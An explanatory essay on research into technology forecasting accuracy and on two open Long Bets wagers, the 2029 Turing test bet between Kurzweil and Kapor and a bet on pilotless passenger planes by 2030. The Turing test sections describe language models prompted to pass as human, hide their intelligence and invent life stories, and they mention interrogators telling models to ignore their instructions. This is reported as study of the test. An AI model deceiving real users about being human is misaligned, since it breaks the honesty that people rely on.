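A later project examined which features of a forecast are associated with accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) traces the project to a report that Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, prepared for the US Defense Department in August 2012. Mullins also co-wrote *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which tested nine attributes of past forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones.

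Experts did have one advantage, in that more of the events they forecast eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This may help explain several near misses on Long Bets, where people who knew an industry well argued that a change was coming and then had to name a year for it.

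The study also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. This is good evidence against the idea that technology forecasters are always too optimistic about dates. As in Albright's study, forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the data were not sufficient to determine why.

Neither study provides much evidence of how far anyone can trust forecasts a decade or more ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, looked for that evidence for the funder Open Philanthropy and found it difficult to learn much of value. He thought that the few existing reviews, including those by Albright and by Fye and colleagues, shared many limitations, and that grading old forecasts himself would take more effort than the results were likely to be worth. He commissioned a follow-up on long-range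 forecasts from the researchers behind the 2013 study, but its results were also hard to learn from.

More recent work avoids having to interpret old forecasts by writing the questions and recording probabilities in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analysed forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, so the test covered about three years at most.

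Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
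| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured.

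These AI forecasts tended to underestimate the pace of progress, while the failed computing predictions on Long Bets were mostly too early. But four AI results are a small sample, and all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. They are better evidence that forecasters missed one large trend than that people now generally underestimate technology.

Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and clearly beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual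 forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. It found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term views, and the most accurate participants held no consistent position on the risks to humanity by 2100. The next group of questions is due in 2030, which will allow a first comparison between the same people's forecasts over three years and over eight.

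## The open wagers on the Turing test by 2029 and pilotless planes by 2030

Two of the wagers that launched Long Bets in 2002 are still open. Kapor and Kurzweil bet on the Turing test, and Mundie and Schmidt bet on pilotless passenger planes. If a machine passes the Turing test by the end of 2029, the money from that bet will go to the Kurzweil Foundation. Otherwise, it will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded.

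### What each man argued

In the statements they published with the bet, Kapor and Kurzweil both treated the test as very hard, because a judge may ask about anything in human life. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a school exam or winning a quiz show, since those depend on stored facts. He doubted that it could talk convincingly about being a person, because people have bodies, senses and feelings, and learn mostly from experience. He argued that much of what they learn is tacit, meaning nobody has put it into words, so a machine that had read a whole library would still lack the knowledge that a sharp judge would ask about.

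Kapor also distrusted the optimists because of their record with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These attracted heavy investment in the 1980s and then disappointed. He thought people compared the brain to a computer because computers were the technology of the time, just as they had earlier compared it to a telephone switchboard.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per connection per second. Computing power was growing exponentially, so he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scientists had already worked out about two dozen of its several hundred regions, he wrote. He predicted that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the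 size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries and record the connections between neurons. Engineers would then copy the brain's methods into a machine and educate the machine.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn from dealing with people. He accepted that a machine would be at a disadvantage because it would have to invent a life story, which most people find harder than remembering one. He concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass the test, and he was betting that one would.

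Developers train today's large language models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then adjust them using human ratings and other feedback. Kurzweil was right that computing power would matter and that machines would learn by reading, but wrong that the software would come from scanning the brain.

Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge is also weaker now. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a language model. They suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. But their judges were volunteers with a few minutes each, whereas Kapor had in mind "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine.

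### The rules of the test

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor, and KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives them in full. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and the two members choose a third with a middle position. If they can't agree, Long Now chooses. The committee writes the detailed procedures, and its main job is to prevent cheating. A trial then goes as follows:

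1. The committee picks three judges and three foils, the people whom the judges compare with the machine. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
2. Each judge chats by text with the machine and with each foil for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
3. The foils and the machine all try to seem as human as possible. None of them has to tell the truth, so the machine may invent a childhood, a job and a family.
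4. Each judge decides whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine.
5. Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

At least two of the three judges must call the machine human, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils. In the invented example below, the machine meets only the first condition.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
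|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2 (verdict: human) | 2 (verdict: human) | 1 (verdict: machine) | 2 |
| Foil A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Foil C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The machine has fooled two judges, but it fails the test because all three foils have a higher median rank. If Judges 1 and 2 had each ranked it one place higher, swapping it with the candidate above, its median rank would have been 3, Foils A and B would each have had a median of 2, and the machine would have passed.

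Luck matters a good deal with so few judges. Suppose a machine imitated people perfectly, so that each judge ranked the four candidates in random order. Across all possible rankings, it would meet the ranking condition in about 56% of trials. A session must include at least three trials, but the rules don't say how many the machine has to pass, so the committee's interpretation could decide the bet. On the ranking condition alone, the perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three trials, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. The condition on verdicts can only lower those figures.

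The definitions also require the judges and foils to be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and the rules give the use of an external computer as an example. This presumably stops judges from using detection software. Read literally, the requirement might also exclude anyone who relies on AI at work, which could make qualified judges hard to find in 2029.

Kurzweil, a committee member or Long Now may call a session before the final one in 2029. If Kurzweil or a committee member calls one, that person must raise the money for it. Kapor and Kurzweil can change the rules only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. Kapor wins if no machine passes by the end of 2029.

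### Tests already run

On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had become the first computer program to pass the Turing test. The conversations lasted five minutes, and judges still identified it as a machine almost 70% of the time, according to *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). Kurzweil chatted with it, found it lacking and published the transcript. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims like this one. Kapor replied "Not at all" when Long Now asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet.

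Jones and Bergen's experiments, first released in 2025, are much stronger evidence. An interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid volunteers recruited online through Prolific. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

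Some models received a minimal prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human. Others also received a persona, which told them to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. As a check on the interrogators, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators chose between one person and one machine in every game, so a rate of 50% means they did no better than guessing.

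| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | Not tested |

The 15-minute test only partly addresses the objection that five minutes is too short. It used 205 people from Prolific, so the fair comparison for LLaMa is with the Prolific group in the shorter test, where interrogators chose it as the human 65% of the time. Its fall to 56% in the longer test could easily be chance. GPT-5's 59% can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 73%, because both the model and the test length changed.

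The choice of judges may matter more than another ten minutes would. Undergraduates picked LLaMa with the persona as the human only 45% of the time, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, although few tried either. The bet's committee can choose judges who know these tricks.

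Other tests are further from the bet's rules. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and recognised the bots 60% of the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such short exchanges can't expose weaknesses in long-term coherence or abstract reasoning. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) also used short chats, in groups that mixed several AI systems with 17 people in total. In an earlier three-player test with no time limit, all but one participant correctly identified GPT-4 Turbo. This suggests that unlimited time helps judges, though the model is now old.

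| Test | Conditions of the bet left unmet |
|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Two-hour interviews, ranking, and two-thirds of judges fooled |
| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | Two-hour interviews, three foils, separate verdicts, ranking |
| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | The same, although the conversations were three times as long |
| Two-minute public game | Two-hour interviews, three foils, ranking |
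| Turing Hotel, 2026 | Two-hour private interviews |

The bet's committee did not choose the judges and foils for any of these tests, so none of them could have settled the bet. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that existing tests did not set out to recruit adversarial judges. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more, with experts in AI or psychology as interrogators.

### Where the bet stands in December 2026

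Neither man appears to have conceded, and Long Now doesn't appear to have scheduled a test. In an interview about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil told Science Friday that he saw no reason to change his date for the Turing test, but that it would probably happen sooner. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* reports that he repeated the year 2029 on the Moonshots podcast in early 2026, but there he was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as expert-level ability across thousands of fields. A machine with that ability could still fail the Turing test.

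In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also proposed a $100,000 bet to Elon Musk on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. Kevin Kelly offered to host the wager on Long Bets, but Musk did not accept the bet.

Forecasters have favoured Kurzweil. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users about the test in this bet. On 30 October 2025, the 525 forecasters who had answered put the chance of an AI passing at 85%. The question closes at the end of 2029. On Manifold, where people trade on future events with play money, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% on 13 July 2025. It resolves as Yes only if Long Now announces that Kurzweil has won.

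Both estimates are more than a year old, and the 85% looks high beside another Metaculus forecast from the same day. Users there expected an AI to pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test around May 2029, with a wide range of uncertainty, which implies only a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. The tests aren't identical, but Kurzweil's win also depends on someone holding the test his bet requires.

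### How a capable machine could still lose

Kapor wins by default if no machine passes under the agreed rules, even if everyone believes one could. The rules clearly imply a final session in 2029, but someone must appoint the committee, find the judges and choose a machine. Three trials would take 72 hours of interviews, so cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. A suitable machine may be harder to obtain, because companies train their commercial models to say they are AI. Jones and Bergen note that a model with no prompt would fail for that trivial reason.

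A machine can also reveal itself by seeming too intelligent. *Learning to Play* (2026) argues that the Turing test discourages highly intelligent behaviour because a machine must avoid looking inhumanly smart. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. According to Wink, who wrote about the 2024 book, Kurzweil says that AI now has to play dumb to trick people because it writes too well and knows too much. In 2002 he had presented superior intelligence as a requirement for passing, but a machine must now also hide that intelligence for two hours at a time.

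Developers can work directly on making a machine seem human. The persona prompt alone raised the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human from 36% to 73%. *HAL* (2026) used transcripts of 557 of Jones and Bergen's games to identify 32 traits that make conversation seem human, then trained models to show them. The bet's rules allow any combination of hardware and software and let the machine lie about its history, so they don't exclude a system built only to pass.

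Kapor's side might still call such a system a trick. Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test, and the rules can be changed if they fail to measure human-level intelligence, which Turing intended the test to do. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't succeed through superficial tricks alone, because interrogators compare it directly with a real person. That is a fair point about a short test, but a machine posing as a shy teenager who uses slang has an excuse for dull or evasive answers. The excuse would become less convincing over two hours with a skilled judge.

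A purpose-built system probably has a good chance of fooling ordinary judges, though nobody has shown that one could fool skilled judges for two hours. Kurzweil would improve his chances by using his right to call a session early, because a failure before 2029 would cost him only the price of the test and would show developers what to fix.

### Pilotless passenger planes by 2030

Mundie claims that commercial passengers will routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030. The case for Mundie is mainly technical, since autopilots already fly most of a typical journey and can land a suitably equipped airliner in fog. The case for Schmidt is that pilots are needed for rare emergencies that nobody programmed for, and that regulators and passengers will want many years of evidence before giving up pilots. As in the Las Vegas bet on driverless cars, much depends on a loose term, because "routinely"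 could mean daily sightseeing trips in one city or a normal way to travel between cities.

China has gone furthest towards the modest version. Its civil aviation regulator certified the design of EHang's EH216-S, a pilotless two-seat electric aircraft, in October 2023, and in March 2025 it authorised two companies to carry paying passengers in it. In the United States, Boeing's subsidiary Wisk is seeking certification for a four-seat pilotless air taxi. Pilotless airliners are much further off. American rules require at least two pilots on every airline flight, and in 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that airlines could not yet show that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise was as safe as having two. Schmidt will almost certainly win if the bet means airliners, but Mundie could reasonably claim to have won if small aircraft like EHang's are making regular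 flights.
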